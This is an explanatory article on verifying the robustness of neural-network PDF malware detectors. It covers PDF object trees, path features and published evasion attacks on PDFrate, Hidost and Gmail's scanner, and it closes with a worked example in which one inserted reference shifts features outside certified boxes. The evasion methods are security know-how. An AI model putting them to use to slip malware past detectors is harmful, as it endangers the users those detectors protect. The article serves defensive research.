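# Certifying PDF malware detectors with neural network verification

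## PDF files, learned detectors and robustness guarantees

A PDF malware detector is a program that labels a PDF file malicious or benign. A learned detector extracts a fixed list of numbers from the file and passes them to a statistical model fitted to thousands of labelled examples. Such models make very few mistakes on files that nobody has edited to fool them. But attackers do edit their files, and accuracy on an ordinary test set does not show whether some edit of a given kind could make a particular malicious file pass as benign. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no edit of that kind can make that file fool a particular detector. The proof covers every attacker limited to that kind of edit, including one who knows the detector completely and uses an unpublished method.

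When the model is a neural network, the proof comes from neural network verification, a group of techniques for showing that a network's output meets some condition for every input in a set. The field has standard file formats and a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) were the first to train and verify a PDF detector using these techniques, in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*. Their proofs apply to vectors of numbers, so what they guarantee about the files an attacker edits depends heavily on how a file is converted into a vector.

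### Objects, references and the tree

A PDF has four parts. The header, on the first line, gives the version of the format. The body holds the objects that make up the document. The cross-reference table lists the byte position of each object, and the trailer marks where a program should begin reading. According to the PDF Association's *Glossary of PDF terms*, the trailer's Root entry leads to the Document Catalog, the document's top-level object.

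Most of the objects that matter here are dictionaries, which are sets of key and value pairs between double angle brackets. A key is always a name and starts with a slash. A value may be a number, a string, an array, another dictionary, or a reference to an object elsewhere in the file. A stream is a dictionary followed by a run of bytes, often in compressed form. The body and trailer of a very small file might look like this:

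```
1 0 obj  << /Type /Catalog
            /Pages 3 0 R
            /OpenAction << /S /JavaScript  /JS 2 0 R >> >>  endobj
2 0 obj  << /Length 44  /Filter /FlateDecode >>
            stream (compressed script) endstream            endobj
3 0 obj  << /Type /Pages  /Count 1  /Kids [ 4 0 R ] >>      endobj
4 0 obj  << /Type /Page  /Parent 3 0 R >>                   endobj
trailer  << /Size 5  /Root 1 0 R >>
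```

Object 1 is the catalog, and "3 0 R" is a reference to object 3. The /Pages entry points to the list of pages. The /OpenAction entry makes the PDF reader run the JavaScript in object 2 as soon as someone opens the document. This is legitimate in itself, because the format allows scripts and ordinary documents contain them. In a malicious file with this structure, the stream in object 2 would hold code that exploits a bug in the PDF reader to give the attacker control of it. Scripts can also appear elsewhere, such as under /Names or inside a form.

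The references do not quite form a tree. Object 4 points back to its parent, object 3, and a program that followed every reference would go round in a circle. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, deal with this by walking outwards from the catalog one level at a time and turning back at any object they have already visited, so that each object keeps only its shortest path. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, who start every path at /Root, the small file above has eleven paths:

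```
/Root/Type          /Root/Pages/Kids         /Root/OpenAction/JS
/Root/Pages         /Root/Pages/Kids/Type    /Root/OpenAction/JS/Length
/Root/Pages/Type    /Root/OpenAction         /Root/OpenAction/JS/Filter
/Root/Pages/Count   /Root/OpenAction/S
```

All this requires a parser that can read the file. Malicious PDFs often break the rules of the format, sometimes because the exploit requires it, but PDF readers may still open them. In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite tests in which each of several parsers failed on hundreds of malware samples. Chen and colleagues used a parser modified to handle such files, and it parsed 3,416 of their 3,448 malicious test files. The other 32 have no tree, so they cannot receive the kind of certificate discussed here.

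### Two feature sets

*Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2012) presents PDFrate, a deliberately crude detector that runs text-search patterns over a file's raw bytes instead of using the file's tree structure. It computes 202 features, such as the number of times the markers /Font and /JavaScript each occur, the length of the field that names the producing software, and the total number of pixels in all images. A random forest, a collection of 1,000 decision trees that vote on the label, then classifies the file. Malformed files cause this method little trouble, but the patterns cannot find markers inside a compressed stream.

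Šrndić and Laskov used the paths themselves as features. Each feature is 1 if its path exists in the file and 0 if it does not. They also tried counting how often each path occurs, but preferred the binary version because it detected malware slightly better. Their files contained over nine million distinct paths, and they kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files. They trained a decision tree and a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin, on these features. Three years later, Šrndić and Laskov (2016) extended the method, merged similar paths, and named the detector Hidost, which is what most later work calls both versions. The verification study of Chen and colleagues uses the Hidost extractor on a smaller collection of files, which gives 3,514 path features.

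The two detectors reported the following results. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that a detector labels malicious.

| Detector and test | Files | Accuracy | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, cross-validation on a public collection | 10,000 | 99.86% | 0.08% |
| PDFrate, files from a university network | 100,000 | 99.76% | 0.24% |
| Structural paths, decision tree | 129,041 | 99.88% | 0.056% |
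| Structural paths, support vector machine | 129,041 | 99.96% | 0.011% |

These figures are historical, for files from 2012 and earlier, and the rows aren't directly comparable because the test files differ. The second row shows why people in this field worry about fractions of a per cent. Only 297 of the 100,000 files from the university network were malicious. PDFrate detected all of them but also flagged 243 benign files. Because malware was so rare, 45% of the alarms an analyst would have to check were false, even though PDFrate classified 99.76% of the files correctly.

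Both detectors were highly accurate, but researchers soon got edited malicious files past them. Even so, Liu and colleagues observe that research on PDF malware still builds mainly on the two detectors' feature sets.

Path features are fairly clearly better suited to verification than PDFrate's features, which is why Chen and colleagues chose them. PDFrate's features depend on one another in awkward ways. Šrndić and Laskov trace one such chain in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. Changing the number of lower-case letters in the author's name alters the length of that field, which alters the file size, which shifts the recorded positions of unrelated form objects. Some of the counts also have no useful upper limit. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker who inserts pages from a benign document can raise the page count to the largest integer the program can store, so a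 proof would have to cover an enormous range of values. A path feature can only move between 0 and 1, and an edit in one part of the tree can affect only the paths that run through that part.

### The detector as a formula

The model that Chen and colleagues verify is a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of 200 units each. Write x for the vector of 3,514 zeros and ones. The network computes

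h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)
z = W₃h₂ + b₃

where the matrices W and the vectors b hold the numbers that training has fixed, roughly 744,000 of them in all. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative entry of a vector by zero and leaves the others alone. The output z has two entries, one score for "malicious" and one for "benign". A last step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, but it never changes which of the two is larger, so for the label one can ignore it:

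f(x) = malicious if z_mal − z_ben > 0, and benign otherwise.

Everything in this formula is linear except ReLU, and ReLU is linear on either side of zero. Once we know which of the 400 hidden units are at zero, the difference between the two scores is an ordinary weighted sum of the inputs. Verification methods rely heavily on this because checking the inputs one at a time is impractical. If an edit can switch 30 features on or off independently, there are more than a billion vectors to check, and realistic edits can affect far more than 30 features.

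### Files that share a vector, and vectors without a file

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give the standard vocabulary for turning files into vectors. A feature mapping φ takes an object p, here a PDF, to a vector x = φ(p) in the feature space, which is the set of possible vectors. They note that φ is neither injective nor surjective in most security settings, so different files can have the same vector and some vectors correspond to no file.

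The small example shows both failures. Adding a second blank page to the file changes no features, because every path it creates already exists. Replacing the script with any other script also changes none, because the features record only that there is a script at a certain place, not what it does. Paths too rare to be on the list of features don't affect the network's input either. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they used an automated attack from earlier work. It produced a great many different PDFs but far fewer different inputs to the network, and they had to rewrite its insertion step to make it effective.

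An unlimited number of files can map to the same feature vector. This mostly helps certification, because a proof about the vector covers all of them. But the detector must also give them all the same label. If a harmless document and a malicious one differ only in the text of the script, no network that uses these features can tell them apart.

Counting feature vectors shows the other failure. If each of the five features at or below /Root/OpenAction in the example can be 0 or 1 while the rest of the vector stays fixed, there are 32 possible vectors. But a path cannot exist without the path above it, so no PDF has a 1 for /Root/OpenAction/S and a 0 for /Root/OpenAction. Only 11 of the 32 vectors follow this rule. Of those 11, at most four can still run the script from /Root/OpenAction, because the action needs both its /S entry, which declares it to be JavaScript, and its /JS entry, which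 leads to the code. These four differ only in /Length and /Filter, and such differences can occur in practice. Many PDF readers do not need a correct length to decode a stream, as Chen and colleagues remark, and malware authors can delete the /Length field to evade a detector.

A realizable attack must therefore produce a working malicious file, not just a feature vector. Pierazzi and colleagues describe four constraints on such an attack: the attacker can make only certain changes, the file must keep its malicious behaviour, it should look plausible to a person, and it must survive any cleaning the defender applies first. Changing one feature on purpose may also change others, which they call side-effect features.

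An experiment in an appendix of Chen and colleagues' paper shows how much this matters in practice. They attacked thirteen neural networks with a method that uses the network's weights to change whichever features most reduce the malicious score, without any limit on how many. On average, the networks labelled only 0.62% of the resulting vectors correctly. The researchers then took 495 malicious files whose behaviour they could observe in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspect files, and made the corresponding changes in the PDFs themselves by deleting or inserting objects. The networks labelled 35.23% of these rebuilt files correctly. The figure rose to 94.25% when an evasion counted only if the file was still malicious in the sandbox, so most of the files that evaded detection no longer behaved maliciously there. This doesn't show that the networks were safe, because the attack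 made no effort to preserve the exploit, and attacks that do are much more successful.

### Local robustness

The property that a certificate establishes can now be stated. Let x be the vector of a malicious file, and let D(x) be a set of vectors around it, the input region. The detector f is locally robust at x if

f(x′) = malicious for every x′ in D(x).

"Local" means that the statement is about one file and its surroundings, so each malicious file needs its own proof. The region D(x) should contain the vector of every file that the stated edits can produce. If it does, a proof for D(x) covers all of those edits. Chen and colleagues build their region from the number of top-level branches of the tree that an attacker may alter. D(x) may also contain vectors without a file, like the 21 impossible ones above, which make the proof harder but don't invalidate it. If the network labels any vector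 in D(x) benign, the proof must fail, even though that vector may correspond to no PDF, or to one in which the script no longer runs. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that a real attack exists.

A study of a detector will usually report a percentage over many test files, and two percentages are in common use. Verified robust accuracy (VRA) is the share of test files for which a verifier has proved that the label stays correct throughout the input region. Estimated robust accuracy (ERA) is the share that keep their correct label under one particular attack. Between the two lies a number that nobody can usually compute, the share of files for which the detector really is robust on the region. When the attack stays inside the same region that the verifier checks, the order is always

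VRA ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ ERA.

A sound verifier never calls a region safe when it contains a vector labelled benign, so every file that counts towards VRA is robust. A robust file has no such vector in its region for an attack to find, so it also counts towards ERA. VRA can be lower than the true share of robust files because some proofs fail although the claim is true, and ERA can be higher because some attacks miss a vector that is there. This ordering is guaranteed only if attacks stay within D(x). An attack that leaves D(x) may defeat a file whose certificate is valid, and ERA can then fall below VRA without contradiction.

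The gap between ERA and VRA can be very wide. Chen and colleagues retrained one network on malicious files in which they had inserted or deleted whole branches of the tree, a common defence that involves no proofs. For insertions within any single branch under the root, this network had an ERA of 84.6% against an attack that uses the network's weights, and a VRA of 0, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between the two. The ERA figures are also unreliable. When the researchers let the same attack insert paths anywhere in the tree, ERA rose to 94.7%. More freedom cannot make the detector harder to evade, since every insertion allowed before is still allowed. The attack must have missed evasions in the larger region, where the true figure can be no more than 84.6%. A poor search cannot inflate VRA in this way, which is the main reason to prefer it, even though a low VRA may only reflect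 an imprecise verifier.

VRA and ERA are of little use without the false positive rate. Chen and colleagues compute both over malicious files only, so a detector that labels every file malicious scores 100% on both. They also report that an earlier attempt to harden a PDF detector by retraining it on evasive files raised its false positive rate to as much as 85%.

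## Attack experiments on detectors without guarantees

Between 2013 and 2017, several groups tested detectors on PDFs edited to fool them. The detectors with the best published accuracy did very badly. The experiments differ in what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and how the researchers made sure the edited files still worked. These differences matter because an attack that breaks the exploit, or that needs the model's weights, is weaker evidence of danger than its success rate suggests.

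### Attacking PDFrate through its website

PDFrate was a research project with a public website where anyone could upload a PDF and get an estimate of how likely it was to be malicious. Šrndić and Laskov attacked this live service without access to its model. They divided an attacker's knowledge into three parts: the features, the training files, and the learning algorithm with its settings. An attacker may know each part well or poorly, and they studied the four of the eight resulting cases in which the attacker knows the features well. This was realistic, since PDFrate's makers had documented 135 of the 202 features and researchers could download one of its training sets.

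The attack only added dummy content that PDF viewers ignore but PDFrate's text-search patterns match, so the exploit was unchanged. This let the attacker set about a sixth of the features freely and increase another sixth. One strategy, mimicry, is to move a malicious file's features towards those of a known benign file. The other is to train a substitute detector on similar data and attack it, in the hope that the modified file also evades the real detector.

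Šrndić and Laskov tried this on 100 malicious files. PDFrate's scores fell from almost 100% to a median of about 33% when the attacker knew only the features, and to about 28% when the attacker also knew the type of classifier and had the training files. With the usual cut-off of 50%, at least half of the files passed as benign in either case. The extra knowledge made little difference, so keeping the model secret was a weak defence. But Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, point out that the attack exploits a flaw in PDFrate's feature extraction. A better extractor might have stopped it.

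### Starting from a benign file

*Looking at the Bag is not Enough to Find the Bomb* (Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto, 2013) describes reverse mimicry, an attack that starts with a benign document instead of a malicious one and inserts a malicious payload. The payload may add only a few paths to the document's tree, while the many paths that made the document look ordinary remain. The attack works against structural detectors as a class and doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. Xu and colleagues note that a person has to craft the file by hand and that the method works only for simple payloads.

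Reverse mimicry, which hides malicious content in a benign PDF, is difficult to certify against. If the detector labels the resulting file benign, a local robustness proof has no correct label to preserve. Chen and colleagues suggest also proving properties of benign files, but leave this to future work.

### Searching with a sandbox

Hidost looked harder to evade than PDFrate. When its makers tested it against what they called the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack", the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. But the test changed feature vectors without building any PDFs, and it allowed only insertions, on the assumption that deletions would break the exploit.

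Xu and colleagues dropped both restrictions. Their attacker can submit any number of variants and see the detector's score for each, but knows only roughly what kind of features the model uses. A program randomly deletes, inserts and replaces parts of a malicious PDF's tree, taking new material from three benign documents. It imitates natural selection by repeatedly favouring the variants with the most benign scores and changing them again. A sandbox opens each variant in an old version of Acrobat Reader and records which web addresses and hosts it tries to contact. The program replaces any variant that no longer behaves like the original.

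This check greatly reduced the number of usable files. Of the 10,980 malicious PDFs in Contagio, a public malware archive, only 1,414 showed network activity in the sandbox, and 1,384 distinct files still worked after the researchers' software took them apart and rebuilt them. PDFrate detected 1,378 of these. Hidost detected only 502, though the files had not yet been altered to evade it. Rebuilding may have changed the structure of some files, but Hidost's result is still remarkable because it had missed only 28 in 5,000 in its makers' own test.

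The experiment used 500 files that both detectors caught. The search found a working, evasive variant of every file against both detectors. On a single desktop computer, it took about 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for Hidost, which was designed to resist evasion. The sample is narrow because all 500 files exploit one of two vulnerabilities in Acrobat Reader, but a real attacker needs only one file that works.

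Xu and colleagues trace the failures to features that correlate with malware in the training data but play no part in the attack. In one example, PDFrate's score fell from 0.998 to 0.43 after the search added ordinary pages. The change in the number of fonts mattered most. Most malicious training files had no fonts, because an exploit needs no visible text, and the model had learned to treat their absence as a sign of malware.

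The Hidost results are more directly relevant to verification because they show which edits a guarantee would have to cover. Of the 2,859 evasive variants the search produced, 761 only added features, 21 only removed them, and 2,077 did both. A perfect guarantee against insertions anywhere in the tree would therefore have stopped about a quarter of the variants. The edits also changed few features. The longest sequence of edits, which had 85 steps and worked on 198 files, affected only 23 of Hidost's 6,087 features.

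For 388 of the 500 files, variants made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate, which the search had not used. Variants made to evade PDFrate evaded Hidost for only two files, probably because changes to the tree also change PDFrate's counts, while the counts can change a lot with little effect on Hidost's paths. In *Classifiers Under Attack*, a talk on the same project, Evans (2016) reported that simple edits got 179 of 380 files past Gmail's scanner.

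### Attacking with labels alone

The search relies on scores to tell which variants are making progress, so Xu and colleagues suggested that hiding the scores might make the search infeasible. Real services often hide them. For example, an email provider may only accept or reject an attachment.

Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, showed that this precaution is not enough. Their attacker learns only whether the detector accepts or rejects a file, knows nothing about its features or training data, and changes files at random with a tool that has no built-in knowledge of PDFs. A sandbox again checks whether each file is still malicious. To get a graded signal from yes-or-no answers, the method counts how many random changes it takes for the detector to accept a file and how many it takes for the file to stop being malicious, then compares the two.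 If the detector accepts the file while it is still malicious, the attack has succeeded.

On the same 500 files, this attack also evaded PDFrate and Hidost every time, with as little as one eightieth of the effort of purely random search. Dang and colleagues then made Hidost stricter, which also caused more false alarms, and limited the attacker to 2,500 queries to the detector. The attack still succeeded on 62% of the files, compared with 8% for a simpler search. It also did better than the method of Xu and colleagues, even though that method has access to the detector's scores. Dang and colleagues suggest that one reason is that if a detector can be fooled, its scores are a poor guide to how malicious a file is.

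### Retraining and its false alarms

Researchers first tried to stop evasion by adding evasive files, labelled malicious, to the training set and retraining the detector. PDFrate's makers had proposed such a defence. When Šrndić and Laskov tested it, it worked against the attack the defender had anticipated, but the detector's accuracy fell below 10% against any other.

Retraining can also make a detector flag harmless files. As evidence, Chen and colleagues cite false positive rates of 85% for PDFs, mentioned earlier, and 67% for Android apps, though neither figure is a good general estimate. Liu and colleagues repeat the PDF figure.

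The 85% comes from a slide in a talk by Evans (2017), *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The slide reports that after two rounds of retraining on evasive files, the 2016 version of Hidost, a random forest, had a false positive rate of 85% on files labelled "Genome" and 53% on benign files from Contagio. "Genome" probably means the benign documents from which the attack borrowed material, since Xu and colleagues use the word in that sense. If so, the rate on those files is high because the evasive files contained pieces of them, and labelling the evasive files malicious trained the model to associate those pieces with malware.

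Two earlier talks, both called *Classifiers Under Attack*, support this explanation. They include versions of the experiment in which the researchers added benign files during retraining. The November 2016 results were preliminary, and Evans (2017) gives fuller ones.

| Training files added | Talk | False positive rate | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | November 2016 | 0% | 100% |
| Evasive files | November 2016 | 77% | 49% |
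| Evasive files and new benign files | November 2016 | 0% | 100% |
| Evasive files, first round | February 2017 | 78% on "Genome", 30% on Contagio | not stated |
| Evasive files, second round | February 2017 | 85% on "Genome", 53% on Contagio | not stated |
| Evasive files and all benign files available to the attacker | February 2017 | 7% | 11% |

The 85% figure is the worst from a series of experiments, probably on the benign files most likely to be wrongly flagged. The results come from talk slides, which have less detail than a full paper, so the differences between the two sets of experiments are hard to explain. The slides do show a trade-off between false alarms and protection. In the preliminary results, adding benign files removed all the protection along with the false alarms, and the best later result still let 11% of the attacks through. In the November talk, accuracy on the ordinary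 test set was 99.83% for all three versions, including the one that flagged 77% of benign samples.

The Android figure appears to be a misreading. It goes back to *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, in which Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks on 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. Their attacker knows the network's weights and can add up to 20 features to an app but cannot remove any. To avoid disturbing the app's code, the attacker adds features only to the manifest, a file that declares the app's components and permissions. Depending on the network, the attack usually succeeded on 60% to 80% of the malicious apps the network had detected before.

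Grosse and colleagues retrained several networks with 20, 100 or 250 evasive examples. For one network, 100 examples reduced the attack's success rate, meaning the share of otherwise detected malware that got through, from 73% to 67%. With 250 examples, the rate rose to 79% on some networks. This is evidence that a small amount of retraining does little good. The experiment also gives the rate of missed malware but no false positive rate, so it doesn't show how often the retrained networks flagged harmless apps.

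How much harm a given false positive rate does in practice depends on how common malicious files are. Liu and colleagues write that PDFs are now the most common malicious attachment in phishing campaigns and that nearly 70% of these emails get past network defences, but they cite these claims from elsewhere and did not measure them. Even if both are right, they concern only malicious emails and do not give the share of all PDFs that is harmful. PDFrate's university test measured a share of 297 files in 100,000, though the figure is old. At that rate, a detector with the 7% false positive rate of the best retrained Hidost would raise about 7,000 false alarms per 100,000 files, and at most 297 correct ones. Few organisations could use such a detector, however well it resisted attack.

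### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack experiment can prove that a detector is not robust by finding one working evasive file. Proving robustness would require ruling out every file an attacker could make, and a search tries only some of them. Xu and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that a detector which withstands their search is robust, because a skilled attacker could make changes that a random search would never find.

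Their own experiment shows that a failed attack can be misleading. The search needed two rounds to succeed on all 500 files against Hidost and four against PDFrate, and each new round reused sequences of edits that had worked, or nearly worked, on other files. If the researchers had stopped after the first round, they would have wrongly reported some files as resistant. In 2013, an attack by Hidost's makers failed on almost every file, which they took as a sign of "surprising robustness". Three years later, a different attack succeeded on all 500 files in the test.

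Retraining has a related weakness, since it trains the model only on attacks that someone has already run. The argument for verification is that a proof over an input region covers every attack in that region, including those no one has thought of.

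## From changes in a PDF to a region of inputs

Anyone who wants a proof must first choose the input region. It should be large enough to cover the edits that attackers really make, but if it also includes the vectors of harmless documents, a network that labels the whole region malicious will raise false alarms. Chen and colleagues derive their regions from the object tree. They point out that the published attacks mostly search for an evasive file by repeatedly inserting objects into the tree and deleting objects from it. They hope that a detector that withstands simple insertions and deletions will make this search harder.

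"On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers" requires only that an edited file have correct syntax, meaning that a parser can read it as a tree. A sandbox could confirm that the file still behaves maliciously, but running one during training would take too much computation. The paper's regions therefore include many edits that break the exploit.

### Why a fixed number of changed features fits badly

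Work on image classifiers often defines the region by a numerical distance and includes every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. The nearest equivalent for path features is the L0 distance, the number of features that differ between two vectors. In the data of Chen and colleagues, changing /Root/Metadata alters at most 4 features, while changing /Root/Pages can alter up to 1,195, about a third of the vector.

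No single limit suits both metadata and pages. With a limit of 4, the region covers anything an attacker might do to the metadata but almost nothing that involves adding pages. But adding pages is a real attack. In a conference talk on the paper, Chen and colleagues show a malicious PDF that Gmail's scanner classified as benign after they inserted 12,188 objects under /Root/Pages. Adding pages can take an attacker little more work than adding metadata, since the pages can come from another document.

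With a limit of 1,195 changes, the region covers the added pages, but the changes can fall anywhere in the tree. An attacker could delete all eleven paths in the small example file, including those that lead to the script, and still have 1,184 changes left to copy the structure of an ordinary document. So the region would contain the vectors of many benign files.

PDFrate's counts, some of which have no useful upper limit, make the problem worse. A hidden unit of the network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight w. If an input can lie anywhere between l and u, its contribution can vary by |w|(u − l). The contribution of a path feature never varies by more than |w|. For a count that can reach the largest 32-bit integer, about 2.1 billion, even a weight of one millionth lets the contribution vary by more than 2,000. Bounds this loose will usually allow either label, so the proof fails.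 A designer could cap the counts, so that a document with 5,000 pages looks the same as one with 500, but the features would no longer be PDFrate's.

### Subtree distance

Chen and colleagues instead count the subtrees directly under the root in which two files differ, whatever the size of the difference. Write S(p) for the set of subtrees under the root of a file p. Their formula takes all the subtrees in either file and removes those that the files share:

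d(p, p′) = #{ (S(p) ∪ S(p′)) − (S(p) ∩ S(p′)) }

If p′ is p with a new /Root/Metadata, the distance is 1. If p′ is p without its /Root/OpenAction, the distance is also 1. But the formula goes wrong for a subtree that exists in both files with different contents. Suppose p′ has extra pages. The old and the new version of /Root/Pages are then two different members of the combined set, neither of them shared, and the formula gives 2. If one compares the subtrees by name only, it gives 0. The accompanying text says that adding pages never takes the distance above 1, and the talk likewise describes distance one as arbitrary changes in one subtree. A definition that agrees with both is

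d(p, p′) = #{ k : Tₖ(p) ≠ Tₖ(p′) }

where k runs over the names that can appear under the root, and Tₖ(p) is whatever the file has under that name, possibly nothing. The feature list of Chen and colleagues has 42 such names.

The distance measures how widely an edit spreads, regardless of its size. Inserting 12,188 objects under /Root/Pages has distance one. Deleting one metadata entry and one entry under /Root/Pages has distance two, though it may change only two features. Because the distance is defined on files rather than feature vectors, it would apply equally well to a detector with other features. The feature set matters only for working out which vectors the edited files can have.

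### Five properties and their boxes

The verifier receives each region as a box, which gives every feature its own lower and upper limit. Chen and colleagues put all the features of a subtree next to one another in the vector, so an edit to one subtree frees a single unbroken run of features and leaves the rest as they were. For insertion within a chosen set of subtrees K, the limits are

xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 if feature i belongs to K, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ otherwise.

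Absent features can rise from 0 to 1, and features already present stay at 1. For deletion the limits are

0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ if feature i belongs to K, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ otherwise,

so present features can fall from 1 to 0 and absent ones stay at 0. Properties A to E differ in the direction of the change and in how many subtrees K may contain.

| Property | Edits the attacker may make | Boxes per file | Boxes for the 3,416 test files |
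|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deletion within one subtree | One for each subtree in the file | 15,672 |
| B | Insertion within one subtree | 42 | 143,472 |
| C | Deletion within two subtrees | One for each pair of subtrees in the file | 33,711 |
| D | Insertion within 41 of the 42 subtrees | 42 | 143,472 |
| E | Insertion anywhere | 1 | 3,416 |

Property B needs 42 boxes per file because the attacker may choose any of the 42 subtrees, including those the file does not have. The 3,416 files therefore need 143,472 boxes. Property D has the same total because there are also 42 ways to choose the one subtree that stays unchanged. Property E leaves no choice, so each file has one box. Deletion needs far fewer boxes than insertion because an attacker can delete only subtrees the file already has. The totals imply that the average malicious test file has between four and five subtrees under its root.

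A file has property B only if the label stays malicious throughout all 42 of its boxes. These boxes vary greatly in size. The example file already has /Root/Type, which has nothing below it, so inserting there changes no features and the box contains a single vector. The features for /Root/Pages alone allow up to 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations.

*Certified Robustness Properties for Security Classifiers*, a poster by Chen, Wang and colleagues, states the insertion and deletion properties for any distance k. In practice, the number of boxes limits the choice of k. Insertion within any two subtrees would need 861 boxes per file, or about 2.9 million for the test set, and insertion within any 21 would need 538 billion per file. Distances of 1, 41 and 42 need far fewer boxes because there are few ways to choose one subtree, all but one, or all of them.

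Some of the properties imply others. The box for E contains every box for D, and each box for B lies inside some box for D, so a file with property E must also have B and D. Similarly, a file with at least two subtrees that has property C must also have A.

### A toy file

Suppose a detector has only three features. Let x₁ be 1 if /Root/OpenAction/JS exists, x₂ be 1 if /Root/Metadata/Type exists, and x₃ be 1 if /Root/Metadata/Length exists. A malicious file with a script and no metadata has the vector (1, 0, 0). Metadata is an obvious thing for an attacker to add, because Šrndić and Laskov found /Metadata among the paths that most strongly indicate a benign file. They suggest that malicious files tend to lack it because attackers want to keep them small.

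Insertion under /Root/Metadata gives the box

x₁ = 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₃ ≤ 1.

The box covers four possible files: the original (1, 0, 0), one with only the type entry (1, 1, 0), one with only the length entry (1, 0, 1), and one with both (1, 1, 1). If the three features are the axes of a cube, the box is the face whose corners are these four files. A verifier has to show that the network labels every point on that face malicious.

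This file has only the script path, so deletion can change only x₁. The resulting box is 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 with x₂ = x₃ = 0, which is the edge of the cube from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0).

The vector (0, 1, 1), which represents a file with the script path removed and both metadata entries added, lies in neither box. Proofs for the two boxes therefore do not cover this file, even though each covers one half of the edit. The full-sized detector has the same gap, because each of the five properties lets features change in only one direction. Chen and colleagues leave out replacement, in which an attacker swaps one piece of a subtree for another, because they say it can often be viewed as an insertion combined with a deletion. But separate proofs for insertion and deletion do not cover the combination. To cover every file within distance one, the box would have to let all the features of the chosen subtree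 vary between 0 and 1, whatever their original values.

This gap is serious because nearly three quarters of the variants Xu and colleagues used to evade Hidost had both gained and lost features, so they would fall outside all five kinds of region. Certifying insertion and deletion separately makes sense mainly if it also makes combined attacks harder, which only attack experiments can show.

### Broken files and fractional values

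Most of the vectors in a box do not belong to working malware. For the small example file, property A gives three boxes, for /Root/Type, /Root/Pages and /Root/OpenAction. The corners of the /Root/OpenAction box are the 32 combinations counted earlier, of which at most four still run the script. Insertion boxes also contain such vectors. For example, Chen and colleagues note that inserting /Root/Names/JavaScript/Names/JS without the /S entry beside it leaves a script that does not work.

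Boxes also contain fractional values. No file has half a path, but the network's formula accepts any real number, and a verifier that works with ranges has to cover everything between 0 and 1. If the malicious score were a plain weighted sum, this would make no difference, because such a sum always takes its lowest value at a corner. A network with ReLU units can take a lower value in between. Suppose that in the toy case the difference between the malicious and the benign score is

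|x₂ + x₃ − 0.5| − 0.25,

which two ReLU units can compute. At the four corners the difference is 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 1.25, so the detector labels all four files malicious. At (1, 0.25, 0.25) it is −0.25, and the label is benign. The detector is robust on every file the attacker can make, but a verifier cannot certify the box.

The extra vectors make the test stricter than necessary, though they cannot make a proof wrong. Training a network to pass the test trains it to label all the extra vectors malicious, including some that belong to harmless documents. For example, deleting all of /Root/OpenAction from the example file leaves six paths, which together describe an empty one-page PDF. Property A requires the label "malicious" for this vector too, so a detector with a valid certificate for the example file must flag an ordinary blank page with the same six paths. Chen and colleagues accept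 that their regions include some non-malicious files as long as the false positive rate on benign PDFs does not rise. This example may cause few false positives, since most real documents have many more than six paths.

Property E is harder to accept because it forces false positives. Its box contains the vector of every document that has at least the paths of the malicious file. Any benign document that stores a compressed script in the same way and runs it on opening has the eleven paths of the example, along with many others, so a network certified for property E on that one file has to flag it. This is the clearest reason to prefer small subtree distances, and it would hold for any training method because it follows from the region itself.

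### When an edit in one subtree changes another

A certificate covers an edit only if the edited file's vector lies in the box. The boxes are based on the assumption that an edit within one subtree affects only that subtree's features, but the Hidost extractor does not guarantee this. It keeps only the shortest path to each object, so a new reference in one subtree can move an object out of another subtree. The argument that follows is an inference from how the two papers describe the extractor and the boxes, and neither paper reports it as a result.

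In the example file, the script is in object 2, and its shortest path is /Root/OpenAction/JS. Suppose an attacker adds one entry to the catalog and changes nothing else:

```
1 0 obj  << /Type /Catalog
            /Pages 3 0 R
            /Metadata 2 0 R
            /OpenAction << /S /JavaScript  /JS 2 0 R >> >>  endobj
```

Object 2 is now directly under the root, as /Root/Metadata. The extractor reaches it there first and turns back when it meets the reference under /JS. The paths below the script therefore move:

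| Path | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| /Root/Metadata | 0 | 1 |
| /Root/Metadata/Length | 0 | 1 |
| /Root/Metadata/Filter | 0 | 1 |
| /Root/OpenAction/JS/Length | 1 | 0 |
| /Root/OpenAction/JS/Filter | 1 | 0 |

The path /Root/OpenAction/JS may disappear too, depending on how the extractor records a repeated reference. The script should still run, because a PDF reader follows the reference under /JS even if another reference exists. The reader would also find a script where metadata should be and would probably ignore it there, though only a test could confirm that.

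The attacker's only change was an insertion under /Root/Metadata, yet two features under /Root/OpenAction have fallen from 1 to 0. The box for insertion under /Root/Metadata fixes those features at 1, so the new vector lies outside it. The vector also lies outside the box for property E, which allows any feature to rise but none to fall. A detector with valid proofs of both B and E could therefore label this file benign.

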